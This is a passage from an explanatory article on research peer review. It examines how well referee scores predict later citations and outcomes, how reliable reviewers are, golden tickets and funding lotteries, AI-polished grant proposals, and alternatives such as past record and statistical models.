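The highest single score predicted well mainly because a paper with one very good score usually has a good average too. When Wang removed the part of the highest score that the average and the number of referees could predict, the gain disappeared. Wang also matched 698 pairs of rejected papers from the same year with the same average and number of referees. In each pair, only one paper had a score that reached the level at which the conference typically accepted papers. Those papers ended up 0.2 percentile points higher, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.8. If two papers have the same average but only one has an enthusiastic referee, that paper's other referees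 must have liked it less, and their doubts seem to have been about as informative as the enthusiasm.

A gain of 6.6 points is modest. The largest budget covers 686 papers, or about 6.5 percent of those rejected. In a normal distribution, the top 6.5 percent average 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, and the rejected papers' citation percentiles have a standard deviation of 26.3. If r is the correlation between average score and citation percentile, then

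$$6.6 \approx r \times 1.96 \times 26.3$$

which gives an r of about 0.13. The same calculation for the smallest budget gives about 0.15. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the best-scored rejected papers probably bunch together just below the acceptance line instead of spreading out as a normal distribution would.

Wang could not trace the citations of 30 percent of the papers. Wang found about 97 percent of the rejected papers from 2017 to 2021 but only 55 to 61 percent of those from 2022 to 2024. The average score's gain at the largest budget would be 9.9 points if every untraced paper did as badly as possible, and 5.1 if they did as well as the traced ones. Minority support's gain would stay slightly below zero in both cases, but without either assumption the missing papers could move it by 30 points in either direction. When Wang left out 2023 and 2024, which have much of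 the missing data, the average score's lead over minority support grew to 11 points, so missing papers are unlikely to have created the lead.

### The golden ticket

Wang designed the study to test the reasoning behind the golden ticket, which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment program one golden ticket since 2017. The technology directorate of the US National Science Foundation described a similar idea in 2023, and the agency proposes trials in its budget request for fiscal year 2027.

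Advocates of the idea argue that averaging favors proposals nobody objects to, and that a lone reviewer who supports a proposal may have noticed something the others missed. Such reviewers are common. In part of one Swiss funding call, 22 percent of the unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. At ICLR, 62 percent of the rejected papers had at least one referee whose score reached the usual acceptance level.

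Wang's results suggest that a funder using scores to spend a little extra money should fund the next proposals in the ranking. They are weaker evidence about real golden tickets, because a reviewer with only one ticket would presumably save it for the proposal they believed in most, and might know things about it that a score doesn't capture. ICLR gives referees a new alias for every paper, so Wang could not tell which paper each referee would have chosen. The scores may also date from after the referees' discussion, in which case some early enthusiasts could already have lowered theirs.

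The results are least precise when few places are available, which is when golden tickets would most likely be used. At the 1 percent budget, minority support gained 3.8 points, but the interval runs from −6.6 to 10.4, so a large benefit and a large loss are both possible.

Average percentiles are also a poor measure of how well a rule finds rare breakthroughs, which golden tickets are meant to find. Suppose one rule selects ten papers at the 60th percentile, while another selects nine at the 50th and one at the 100th. The second rule's average is lower, at 55, but a funder looking for a breakthrough would prefer it. Wang did not test how often each rule found papers at the very top.

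There is little evidence from actual use. The published study of Villum's program relies on interviews and surveys about how grantees perceive risk. The evidence closest to a test of outcomes comes from ARPA-E, a US energy research agency whose program directors choose projects themselves. According to Wang's summary of work by Goldstein and Kearney, the directors favored proposals that reviewers disagreed about, and the projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term.

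Disagreement among referees may be a more useful signal than one referee's enthusiasm. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that highly cited ICLR papers were more likely to have received divided scores. In Wang's data, selecting papers by variance did 3 points better than selecting them by minority support at the largest budget, though it did not clearly beat a random draw. The two rules differ mostly over papers like C, which one referee hated and the others liked. Perhaps lone critics are wrong more often than lone supporters are right. Wang did not test this directly, but it would matter to funders such as the ESRC, where one bad review was associated with a much lower chance of funding.

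### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, the chairs of another machine learning conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), had two independent committees review about a tenth of its submissions. They report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. The share would have been about a quarter if both had chosen at random. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment and report a similar result in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

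Cortes and Lawrence also estimated that, after correcting for some referees being harsher than others, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion that other referees didn't share. Averaging several scores cancels out some of this personal opinion, which helps explain why the average did better than one referee's enthusiasm at ICLR.

Seven years after the conference, researchers looked up citations for all 414 accepted papers and for the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could find. They used the logarithm of citations so that a few famous papers would not dominate. The correlation between average reviewer score and citations was 0.22 among rejected papers but only 0.05 among accepted ones, not significantly different from zero. They concluded that the reviewing was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

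Range restriction accounts for some of this difference. If scores are normally distributed and a conference accepts the top quarter, accepted papers' scores vary about two thirds as much as those of rejected papers. If the link were equally strong at every score level, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would then imply one of about 0.15 among accepted papers. The actual correlation among accepted papers is 0.05, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.05 to 0.15, so the NeurIPS data only just conflict with an equally strong link, if at all.

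ICLR's results for 2020 are more consistent with an equally strong link between scores and citations among rejected and accepted papers. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) found a rank correlation between scores and citation rates of 0.22 among rejected and withdrawn papers and 0.17 among papers accepted as posters, the ordinary form of acceptance. Across all submissions the correlation was 0.46. Tran and colleagues attribute most of the gap between that figure and the two lower ones to the publicity that comes with acceptance, which raises the citations of papers that also have high scores.

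Publicity probably explains only part of the gap, because splitting the papers into accepted and rejected groups also narrows the range of scores in each, which lowers the correlations. Under the same assumptions as before, correlations of 0.22 and 0.17 within the groups imply a correlation of about 0.3 for all submissions if acceptance had no effect. The rest of the 0.46 could come from publicity, or from the conference's decision-makers recognizing good papers that had middling scores. A correlation of 0.3 is at the top of the range that seemed plausible for NIH applications, although papers should be easier to judge than research plans.

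### The rejected papers that became famous

The best-known evidence against referees comes from medicine. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the others eventually appeared elsewhere. The journals had rejected all 14 of the papers that later received the most citations.

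This sounds worse than it is. Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, a blog post, points out that the journals accepted only 6.2 percent of submissions. If they had drawn lots, the chance of rejecting all 14 would have been

$$(1 - 0.062)^{14} \approx 0.41$$

The most-cited paper the journals accepted ranked fifteenth among the 1,008 manuscripts. If they had picked their 62 acceptances at random, their most-cited paper would have ranked about sixteenth on average, so they did about as well at the very top as a lottery would have. The journals are therefore unlikely to have been very good at spotting outstanding work. If they had been three times as likely to accept each of the top 14 papers as an ordinary one, they would have had only about a 6 percent chance of rejecting all 14. The result doesn't show that they were biased against such work, however.

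The result is also almost no evidence about referees, because editors rejected 12 of the 14 without sending them out for review. They rejected more than 700 of the manuscripts without review, according to *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (Physics Today, 2014). In *Peer review and gatekeeping* (*BMJ*, 2014), Bloom objected that people who blame peer review for such rejections confuse it with editors' gatekeeping. Editors sometimes turn down a good paper because it doesn't suit their readers.

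The referees' own scores were somewhat informative about later citations. Clancy reports in *What does peer review know?* that among 89 manuscripts the journals reviewed and rejected, those with better initial reviews tended to receive slightly more citations. The relationship was also positive among 40 manuscripts they reviewed and accepted, but too weak to distinguish from chance.

Paine and Fox judged editors' decisions in ecology more favorably. They asked authors about the history of 10,580 published papers. Editors were only 23 percent as likely to reject a future high-impact paper before review as an ordinary one, and 41 percent as likely to reject it after review. A high-impact paper was one in the most-cited tenth of the journal that finally published it, a definition that reduces the influence of journal prestige. Only 3.8 percent of rejected papers drew more citations than the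 median paper in the journal that had rejected them. That figure makes the journals' decisions look better than they were, since most rejected papers moved to less prominent journals, where they may have found fewer readers. Only 24 percent of the authors replied, and the survey missed papers that were never published.

### Why scores predict citations in some samples and not others

Sample size explains many of the conflicting results. The last column of the table shows roughly how large a correlation must be to reach statistical significance in each sample.

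| Sample | Papers | Correlation of scores with citations | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2020, rejected or withdrawn | Over 1,500 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected | 680 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Medical journals, reviewed and rejected | 89 | Weak, positive | 0.21 |
| ICLR 2020, posters | Several hundred | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 414 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| *American Sociological Review*, published | 167 | Not significant | 0.15 |
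| ICLR 2020, short talks | 107 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| ICLR 2020, full talks | 48 | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Medical journals, accepted | 40 | Positive, not significant | 0.31 |

Scores were informative in all three samples of rejected papers. Most of the samples where they seemed uninformative were too small to detect a correlation of 0.15, and all of them contained only accepted papers, whose scores cover a narrow range. Only one fairly large sample of accepted papers, from NeurIPS, had a correlation near zero. Clancy also cites a study by Card and DellaVigna of about 30,000 submissions to four leading journals in economics, a field where authors usually post drafts before publication. Better reviews again went with more citations, including among rejected papers.

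How researchers count citations also matters. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked authors who had submitted several papers to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning to rank their own work. For each author, they compared the papers the author ranked highest and lowest, and the papers the referees scored highest and lowest. The table shows average citations over the following 16 months.

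| Papers compared | Accepted: best | Accepted: worst | Rejected: best | Rejected: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| By referees' final score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Only the gaps based on the authors' rankings were statistically significant, and Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than referees do. Among accepted papers, the authors' advantage depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and its referees scored below the authors' other submissions. Because the comparison covers 280 authors, that paper adds about 3.5 citations to the average for the papers authors ranked best and to the average for the papers referees scored worst. Without it, the gap would be about 10 citations using authors' rankings and 11 using referees' scores. Among rejected papers, the authors' advantage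 does not depend on that paper.

The referees' weak predictions for rejected papers are compatible with Wang's results. Wang had many more papers and used percentiles, which stop a few famous papers from dominating. Su and colleagues also compared papers by the same author, so their comparison did not measure whether referees could recognize that one author's work was generally better than another's. That ability would help a conference choosing among thousands of papers by different people.

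Referees of papers, like grant referees, may be judging something other than future citations. Clancy describes a study of the *American Sociological Review* by Teplitskiy and Bakanic, who found that referees in the 1970s never explicitly discussed a paper's citation prospects and seldom commented on its topic. NeurIPS referees were asked separately to judge, yes or no, whether a paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, that judgment correlated at 0.16 with later citations, compared with 0.05 for the main quality score.

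Among the accepted NeurIPS papers, the best predictor of citations was the referees' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes referees more confident and attracts more citations. Popular topics could have the same effect, because more referees know them well and more researchers work on them and can cite the papers.

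## How often a second panel would choose differently

When two committees at NeurIPS judged the same papers, each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. Funders seldom run this experiment, because a second panel costs as much as the first. Researchers have approximated it by sending old proposals to new referees, or by simulating new panels from the scores of real ones. The results matter for prediction as well as fairness, because a score that depends heavily on who gave it cannot predict much.

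### How disagreement limits prediction

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from their common part, the average score that all suitable referees would give an application. The rest is personal opinion. If a funder picks referees at random, personal opinion raises some scores and lowers others regardless of how the projects later turn out, so a score can predict an outcome only through the common part:

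$$\text{correlation of score with outcome} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}} \times \text{correlation of common part with outcome}$$

Because the correlation on the right cannot exceed 1, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability.

Using more referees raises this limit. If one referee has a reliability of r, the average of n referees has

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

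With r = 0.2 and three referees, the reliability of the average score is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, and the ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.65. The last column of the table shows the share of winners that a second set of referees would also choose, assuming the funder supports a fifth of the applications and scores follow a normal distribution. If both sets of winners were chosen by lottery, they would overlap by 20 percent on average.

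| Referees per application | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation with an outcome | Winners a second set would also choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 57% |

Low agreement among referees limits how well their scores can predict later outcomes, but it doesn't mean the scores predict nothing. In this example, the average of three referees' scores could correlate with later citations at 0.65, at 0.2 or not at all. High agreement doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either, because referees can make the same mistake, such as overrating everyone from a famous university.

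In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists re-review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. For overall impact, they estimated that three reviewers had a reliability of only 0.2 and that it would take 12 to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suggest that this may be because reviewers can count past grants and papers, which people can do consistently whether or not it is a good way to judge a project.

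The ceiling applies to referees drawn at random, so a well-chosen referee can exceed it. At the Danish foundation, specialists' scores best predicted citations. But *Why do reviewers disagree?* reports that in Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for subject expertise disagreed about 15 percent more than others, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A funder that selected referees who tend to agree might therefore get worse forecasts.

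### New referees for old proposals

Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) ran the best-known test, on proposals to the US National Science Foundation. They took 25 funded and 25 rejected proposals from each of three fields (chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics) and sent all 150 to new referees, usually three or four per proposal. When they ranked the 50 proposals in each field by the new scores, about 25 percent had moved between the top and bottom halves. They called these reversed decisions and concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on its merits and half on "the luck of the reviewer draw".

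The "half" is relative to what chance would produce. Drawing lots would have changed the decision on 50 percent of the proposals, and perfect agreement would have changed none, so 25 percent is halfway between them.

Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that the count of reversals was a dramatic way of restating an ordinary correlation. The old and new average scores correlated at 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62 in the three fields. If scores are normally distributed, the share of proposals that land in opposite halves is

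$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

which is 27 to 30 percent for those correlations. The reversals therefore contain almost no information that the correlations do not. Harnad also pointed out that nobody at the foundation had remade any decisions. Program directors read the referees' comments as well as their scores, and in economics they also had a panel's advice, which the experiment did not repeat. The new referees knew that their scores would not count.

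These are good objections to the word "reversal", but correlations of about 0.6 still leave a lot to luck when money is scarce. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.6, if a funder supports half of all proposals, a second set of referees would choose about 70 percent of the same winners. If it supports a fifth, they would choose only about half of the same winners. The overlap falls even though the referees are no worse at their job, because with fewer places, a larger share of the winners is close to the cutoff.

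*Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) studied actual funding decisions at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. In 2009, 45 panels of 7 to 13 members scored 2,705 proposals, and the council funded 620. For each proposal, Graves and colleagues simulated slightly different panels by drawing at random from its real panel members' scores, so that one member's score might count twice and another's not at all. They then checked whether the proposal stayed on the same side of the funding line.

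| Result across the simulated panels | Proposals | Share of all 2,705 |
|---|---|---|
| Always funded | 255 | 9% |
| Sometimes funded | 788 | 29% |
| Never funded | 1,662 | 61% |

Of the 620 proposals that won, 365 (59 percent) sometimes lost. A single losing draw was enough to put a proposal in the "sometimes" group, so the 59 percent is not a typical winner's chance of losing. The council could fund only 23 percent of all proposals, so the 9 percent that always won made up 41 percent of the actual winners.

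The simulation could also make decisions look more stable than they are. The scorers had all heard the same one or two members present each proposal and the same discussion of it, whereas a separate panel would have had a different discussion. Graves and colleagues expected two real panels to differ more than their simulated ones. The result on rejections is more reassuring, because 80 percent of the rejected proposals won funding in none of the draws.

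### Zero agreement on good applications

Pier and colleagues (2018) reported the most pessimistic figure. They asked 43 experienced reviewers to judge 25 R01 applications that NIH had funded, some immediately and others after a revision. The reviewers' 83 scores had a reliability of zero, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.14. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that individual reviewers gave worse scores when they listed more weaknesses, but differed in how bad a score they gave for the same number.

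In two studies, discussion did not bring separate panels closer together, so agreement within a panel is poor evidence that another panel would agree with it. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), an earlier presentation on the same research, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After they met in panels, agreement rose to 0.67 within each panel but was −0.05 between panels. Wang describes a similar result by Fogelholm and colleagues, who had two panels score the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

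Some people have cited the zero as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, replied that it came from looking only at good applications. This is another case of range restriction. If all the applications are about equally good, reliability falls toward zero even when referees disagree no more than usual. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer's score and 0.61 for the average of three. When Erosheva and colleagues restricted the sample to less than about the top 70 percent of applications, the estimate dropped to zero.

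Their demonstration probably exaggerates the effect, because they used the same scores to choose the best applications and to measure how well reviewers agreed about them. An application can reach the top half partly because its reviewers were generous, so the average scores in that half differ less than the applications themselves do. In a simple model with the NIH figures, their method gives a reliability of zero for the top half, but new reviewers judging the same applications would have a reliability of about 0.24.

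Different reviewers had already selected the experiment's 25 applications in an earlier NIH review. If these were roughly the top 18 percent, as Erosheva and colleagues assume, the same model predicts a reliability of 0.10 to 0.21 for one new reviewer, depending on how accurate that selection was. The narrow range of quality among the applications therefore explains most of the gap between 0.34 and zero, though perhaps not all of it. With so few scores, a true value of about 0.1 could easily have produced an estimate of zero.

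The table compares these results with those of other funders. The Austrian and Australian figures come from a list of earlier studies that Erosheva and colleagues compiled.

| Applications | Number | Reliability of one referee | Reliability of the average | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation, half of them funded | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.69–0.82 |
| Austrian Science Fund, all | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
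| Four Norwegian funders, all | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 | 0.71–0.81 |
| NIH, all | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Australian Research Council, best 78% | 2,331 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 | 0.66–0.68 |
| NIH, all eventually funded (Forscher) | 48 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| NIH, all eventually funded (Pier) | 25 | 0–0.08 | 0–0.22 | 0–0.47 |

Across the full range of applications, disagreement among referees typically sets a ceiling of 0.7 to 0.8 on the correlation between scores and later citations. The correlations in earlier sections were mostly 0.3 or less, so disagreement is not the main reason that scores predict citations poorly. If the average score from three NIH reviewers correlated with citations at 0.3, using an unlimited number of reviewers would raise the correlation only to 0.3/0.78, or about 0.38. Scores predict citations poorly mostly because what referees agree about is only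 loosely related to citations, and because citations depend partly on luck.

Peer review can have zero reliability among good applications without being arbitrary as a whole. But funders with low success rates have to choose among good applications, so the bottom two rows of the table describe the difficult part of their job better than the 0.61 does.

Training harsh or lenient referees would not help much. In the Norwegian data, stable differences between referees accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in how far they disagreed. Most of the disagreement came from how particular referees reacted to particular applications. Adding referees is the surest remedy, but these funders had three to five per application and would need 8 to 14 to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for "good".

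### Applicants and a panel judge the same proposals

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, has tried distributed peer review, an inexpensive way to get more referees in which all applicants to a call also review other applicants' proposals. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work, compared this method with a traditional panel on a humanities call that drew about 140 proposals (RoRI, *Researchers optimistic about Distributed Peer Review*, 2024). Each applicant scored four or five proposals, and the foundation discarded extreme scores before averaging. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues report the full evaluation in *Applicants as Reviewers* (2025).

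Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025) report in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* that the panel selected 11 proposals, only three of which were among the 10 selected using the applicants' scores. They call this a modest overlap and add that the panel had shortlisted nine of the applicants' ten choices and discussed eight of them at its meeting. The Volkswagen Foundation cites those eight as evidence of a high level of agreement.

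Three shared proposals is a small overlap, but two lotteries would have shared fewer than one on average, with about a 3 percent chance of sharing three or more. When a funder supports only one proposal in 13, even fairly similar rankings produce different winners. In the normal model, an overlap of three corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two sets of scores, not far below the correlations that Cole and colleagues found. With so few winners, one shared proposal more or less would change that estimate considerably.

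The comparison cannot show which method chose better projects. Together, applicants spent a median of about 12 hours reviewing each proposal, compared with 45 minutes to 4 hours for the panel. They finished in 6 weeks, while the panel took 13 or 14. Applicants had a reason to mark down their rivals, but the evaluation found little sign that they did.

Tom Stafford, a cognitive scientist who worked on the study, draws a stronger conclusion in a personal commentary, *Distributed Peer Review*. He writes that a second round of the same process would very probably choose different winners, and that no number of extra referees would produce a stable ranking. The second claim seems too strong, because an overlap beyond chance suggests that the two groups shared some standards, and under the averaging formula any reliability above zero approaches 1 with enough referees. But the claim may well hold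 for any number of referees a funder could realistically recruit. Stafford suspects that referees apply different criteria, some caring most about methods and others about impact. If so, averaging their scores would produce a compromise between criteria rather than a better estimate of one quality.

### Drawing lots near the line

If a second panel would choose many different winners, chance already affects who gets funded, and a funder might as well use it openly to decide the close cases. Gigerenzer and colleagues quote a description of the current system as "a lottery without the benefits of randomness". In a partial lottery, the funder accepts the clearly best applications, rejects the clearly weak ones and draws lots among the rest. Graves and colleagues suggested this for Australia in 2011, and the team that ran the NIH experiment suggested something similar, with reviewers removing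 the weaker applications first.

Heyard and colleagues (2022), whose work on the Swiss National Science Foundation Wang summarizes, identify close cases with a hierarchical model, which separates differences between proposals from differences between the people scoring them. The model gives each proposal a range of plausible ranks instead of a single rank. Suppose there is money for ten grants. A proposal that plausibly ranks between 2nd and 7th gets one, and a proposal between 14th and 25th does not. A proposal between 6th and 15th could fall on either side of the cutoff, so it enters the lottery for the remaining grants.

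The result depends heavily on the width of the ranges, which someone has to choose because the data can't determine it. The table uses the earlier example of three referees, a reliability of 0.43 and enough money to fund a fifth of applications. It shows how far the winners exceed the average applicant on the common part of the scores, scaled so that strict ranking equals 100.

| Rule | Applications in the draw | Winners' lead over the average applicant |
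|---|---|---|
| Fund strictly by score | None | 100 |
| Draw among those whose 50% range crosses the line | 29% | 85 |
| Draw among those whose 90% range crosses the line | 73% | 32 |
| Draw among everyone | 100% | 0 |

Here, a 90 percent range would discard about two thirds of what the referees know, even though it sounds like ordinary scientific caution. A 50 percent range would keep most of that knowledge.

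The main argument against lotteries is that two proposals can be statistically indistinguishable while one is still more likely to be better. If referees' scores give proposal A a 55 percent chance of being better than proposal B, a funder that chooses between them at random is less likely to pick the better one, with no gain in the expected quality of its grants. Among the rejected conference papers described earlier, those with higher average scores later did better than a random draw. Still, the loss near the payline may be small. Wang cites a study of the heart institute's stimulus grants in which 165 projects below the payline had about the same citation impact per dollar as 458 above it, though this does not establish that the two groups were equal.

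The case for a lottery therefore depends on other benefits. Supporters hope it would protect unconventional projects, and a draw has no bias for or against anyone who reaches it. It might also make winning less of an honor, which could shrink the advantage that narrow winners of Dutch career grants had in later competitions. Researchers could also measure the effect of funding directly by comparing winners and losers who differ only by chance, which almost no study so far has been able to do.

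Cost savings are a weaker argument for a lottery than they first appear, because a lottery held after a full review would leave most costs in place unless the funder also asked for shorter applications. The Australian funding round cost about A$48 million. Applicants bore 85 percent of that, spending a median of 22 working days per proposal, and reviewing accounted for 9 percent. The applications were 70 to 120 pages long, and only nine of those pages described the research plan.

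The money might instead go toward better review. Graves and colleagues estimated that larger panels of 11 members would cost about A$18,500, or 3 percent of the average grant, for each additional decision that became reasonably certain. Stafford argues that unstable decisions are as good a reason to improve reviewing as to give up on it, and thinks training and clearer instructions could greatly reduce disagreement. But the Norwegian researchers expect only modest gains from clearer criteria, and note that a recent review of ten controlled trials found no clearly effective way to train reviewers.

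Reviewers seem to find it easier to screen out weak proposals than to pick the best ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33–35 percent of the top-scoring ones. This supports using reviewers to filter applications before a lottery. But part of the difference is arithmetic, because if reviewers consider only a minority of applications fundable, they will agree more often on rejections than on awards even by chance.

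Some funders have used lotteries to award grants. New Zealand's Health Research Council awards one of its schemes by ballot among applications that pass peer review, and its applicants favored the idea by about two to one, according to Wang. Scientists surveyed elsewhere rejected a pure lottery but accepted one after screening. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* describes the Volkswagen Foundation's use of partial randomization in *Experiment!*, a program for risky projects in science and engineering. It ran from 2013 to 2020/21 and made 183 grants from more than 5,000 applications. These cases show that lotteries are workable and that many researchers will tolerate them, but not whether the projects turn out better or worse than a panel's choices.

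### When AI helps write the proposals

Funders may find it harder to distinguish between applications as more researchers write them with AI. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, examined the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, where proposals must score at least 70 percent to be eligible. About 5 percent fell short in the latest round, compared with about 20 percent in earlier years. Bulla and Mikula argue that language models now let almost anyone write a polished proposal, so good writing no longer indicates good science, and that choosing among so many high-scoring proposals resembles a lottery. They recommend that funders consider using actual lotteries.

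If scores are becoming more similar, reliability should fall even when referees disagree no more than before. If AI removed half of the real variation between proposals in the earlier example, one referee's reliability would fall from 0.20 to 0.11, the reliability of an average of three from 0.43 to 0.27, and the ceiling on prediction from 0.65 to 0.52. One Norwegian funder, the Foundation Dam, already shows this pattern. Its referees disagreed the least of the four funders, but their reliability was also the lowest because its applications received such similar scores.

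The drop from 20 to 5 percent does not by itself show that scores have bunched. If scores are normally distributed, their spread could have halved around the same average, or every score could have risen by 0.8 standard deviations with no change in spread. In the second case, referees could rank proposals as well as before, at least until scores approached the top of the scale. With 95 percent of proposals above the threshold, it has little effect on who wins, so the important question is how well scores separate the proposals near the funding line.

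The timing is consistent with AI having raised scores, but Bulla and Mikula describe the two trends only as coinciding. Referees may also have become more generous, or weaker applicants may have stopped applying. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found that scores were already generally high in earlier rounds of the program, with strong agreement among referees.

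Even if AI is the cause, it could make referees' predictions better or worse. Referees who rewarded fluent English and professional grant writing were partly measuring something other than the research. If every proposal is now equally fluent, differences in score could reflect the science more closely. But if a vague or confused proposal used to be a sign of vague or confused thinking, referees have lost a useful clue. Comparing the new fellows' scores with their later work could help to decide between these possibilities, but their fellowships have barely begun.

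## Other ways to predict: past record, statistical models and language models

Even if referees predict poorly, they may still predict better than any alternative a funder has. Testing this requires comparing referees and the alternatives on the same cases. A Nigerian business competition allows an unusually full comparison, because judges scored thousands of plans, applicants answered detailed surveys, and researchers later followed both winners and losers.

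### Which Nigerian firms would succeed

McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, studied the first round of YouWiN!, a competition for Nigerians aged 40 or younger who wanted to start or expand a firm. It drew 23,844 applications in 2011, and 4,517 people who passed a first screening submitted full business plans. The judges' scores determined the 2,400 semifinalists. The 480 with the best scores nationally or in their region won outright, and the organizers chose another 720 winners by lottery. Grants averaged almost $50,000.

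The lottery showed that a grant raised survival, employment, sales and profits. McKenzie and Sansone therefore analyzed winners and non-winners separately.

The 20 judges knew the local business environment and typically spent 30 to 45 minutes on each plan, without seeing the applicant's name. They scored each plan on ten criteria, for a total out of 100. The organizers had asked them which firms were most likely to succeed, so their task was much closer to forecasting than that of most grant referees.

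Their scores did not predict success. Among non-winners, the scores had no significant relationship with survival, employment, sales or profits three years later, and the estimates were slightly negative. Winners with better scores had more employees, but this link was no longer significant after adjusting for grant size.

McKenzie and Sansone then tried predicting outcomes from two short lists of characteristics that economists had thought important, such as age, sex, ability and type of business. They also tried three machine learning methods that could use any of 566 variables. They fitted each model to 80 percent of the firms and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a non-winner would be running a business.

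| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Same guess for every firm | 59% |
| Judges' scores | No better |
| Economists' two models | 64% and 67% |
| Machine learning | 60–66% |
| One test of abstract reasoning | 67% |

The reasoning test predicted outcomes as well as anything else, but the researchers gave it in later surveys, so the organizers could not have used it to choose winners. Some of the models' advantage also came from age and sex. Women who did not win were less likely than men to be running a business, but a funder could hardly reject them for that reason. The models still beat the judges when McKenzie and Sansone removed both variables.

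The best models' predictions of non-winners' sales and profits correlated at about 0.36 with the actual results, slightly above the top of the range that seemed plausible for NIH panels across all applications. No method reached 0.2 for winners' sales and profits. Much of what the models could predict was whether a firm existed at all, and 94 percent of the winners' firms did.

None of the methods was good at finding the most successful firms. Guessing would identify 10 percent of the firms in the top tenth. The judges' scores identified 13 to 16 percent, and most of the models around 20 percent. Each test group had only about 21 such firms, so the judges found roughly one more per group than guessing would.

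### Why the judges and the models both struggled

McKenzie and Sansone checked several explanations for the weak predictions. Non-winners' scores ranged from 2 to 73, so the judges had not given everyone similar marks. Better scores did not go with better results even at the low end, so the judges were not good at spotting bad plans either. More data would probably not have helped machine learning much, since its prediction error for one outcome was 1.55 with 80 percent of the training data and 1.54 with all of it.

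McKenzie and Sansone conclude that success in business is inherently hard to foresee. That probably explains much of the judges' poor prediction, but inconsistent judging could also contribute. An independent team rescored 204 plans, and its average was within 0.4 points of the original average. This is only weak evidence of reliability, because two teams can have the same average and still rank the plans very differently. Judges also did better in a smaller competition in Ghana, which McKenzie and Sansone cite. Fafchamps and Woodruff found that survey answers and judges' evaluations each had some predictive power there.

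### Past publications

Research funders can use a detailed public record of what each applicant has already produced, which the Nigerian judges mostly lacked. Győrffy, Herman and Szabó (2020), in *Research funding*, found that in Hungary past performance predicted later scientific output better than reviewers' scores did. This fits the EMBO results, where selecting applicants by citation ranking worked about as well as selecting them by committee.

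When such comparisons cover only funded projects, range restriction can make them unfair to referees. Suppose referee scores and past record each correlate at 0.3 with later output among all applicants, and at 0.2 with each other. If the funder supports the top-scoring fifth of applicants, the correlation with later output among those funded falls to about 0.15 for referee scores but only to 0.27 for past record. Past record then looks almost twice as good a predictor, only because the funder selected on referee scores.

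A funder can also use both past record and scores. Even if past record is the better single predictor, scores could still add predictive information, as Li and Agha found at the NIH.

### Language models that agree with referees

Language models can assess the proposal itself, at a much lower cost than a referee. Most studies of these models have tested whether their scores match the referees'.

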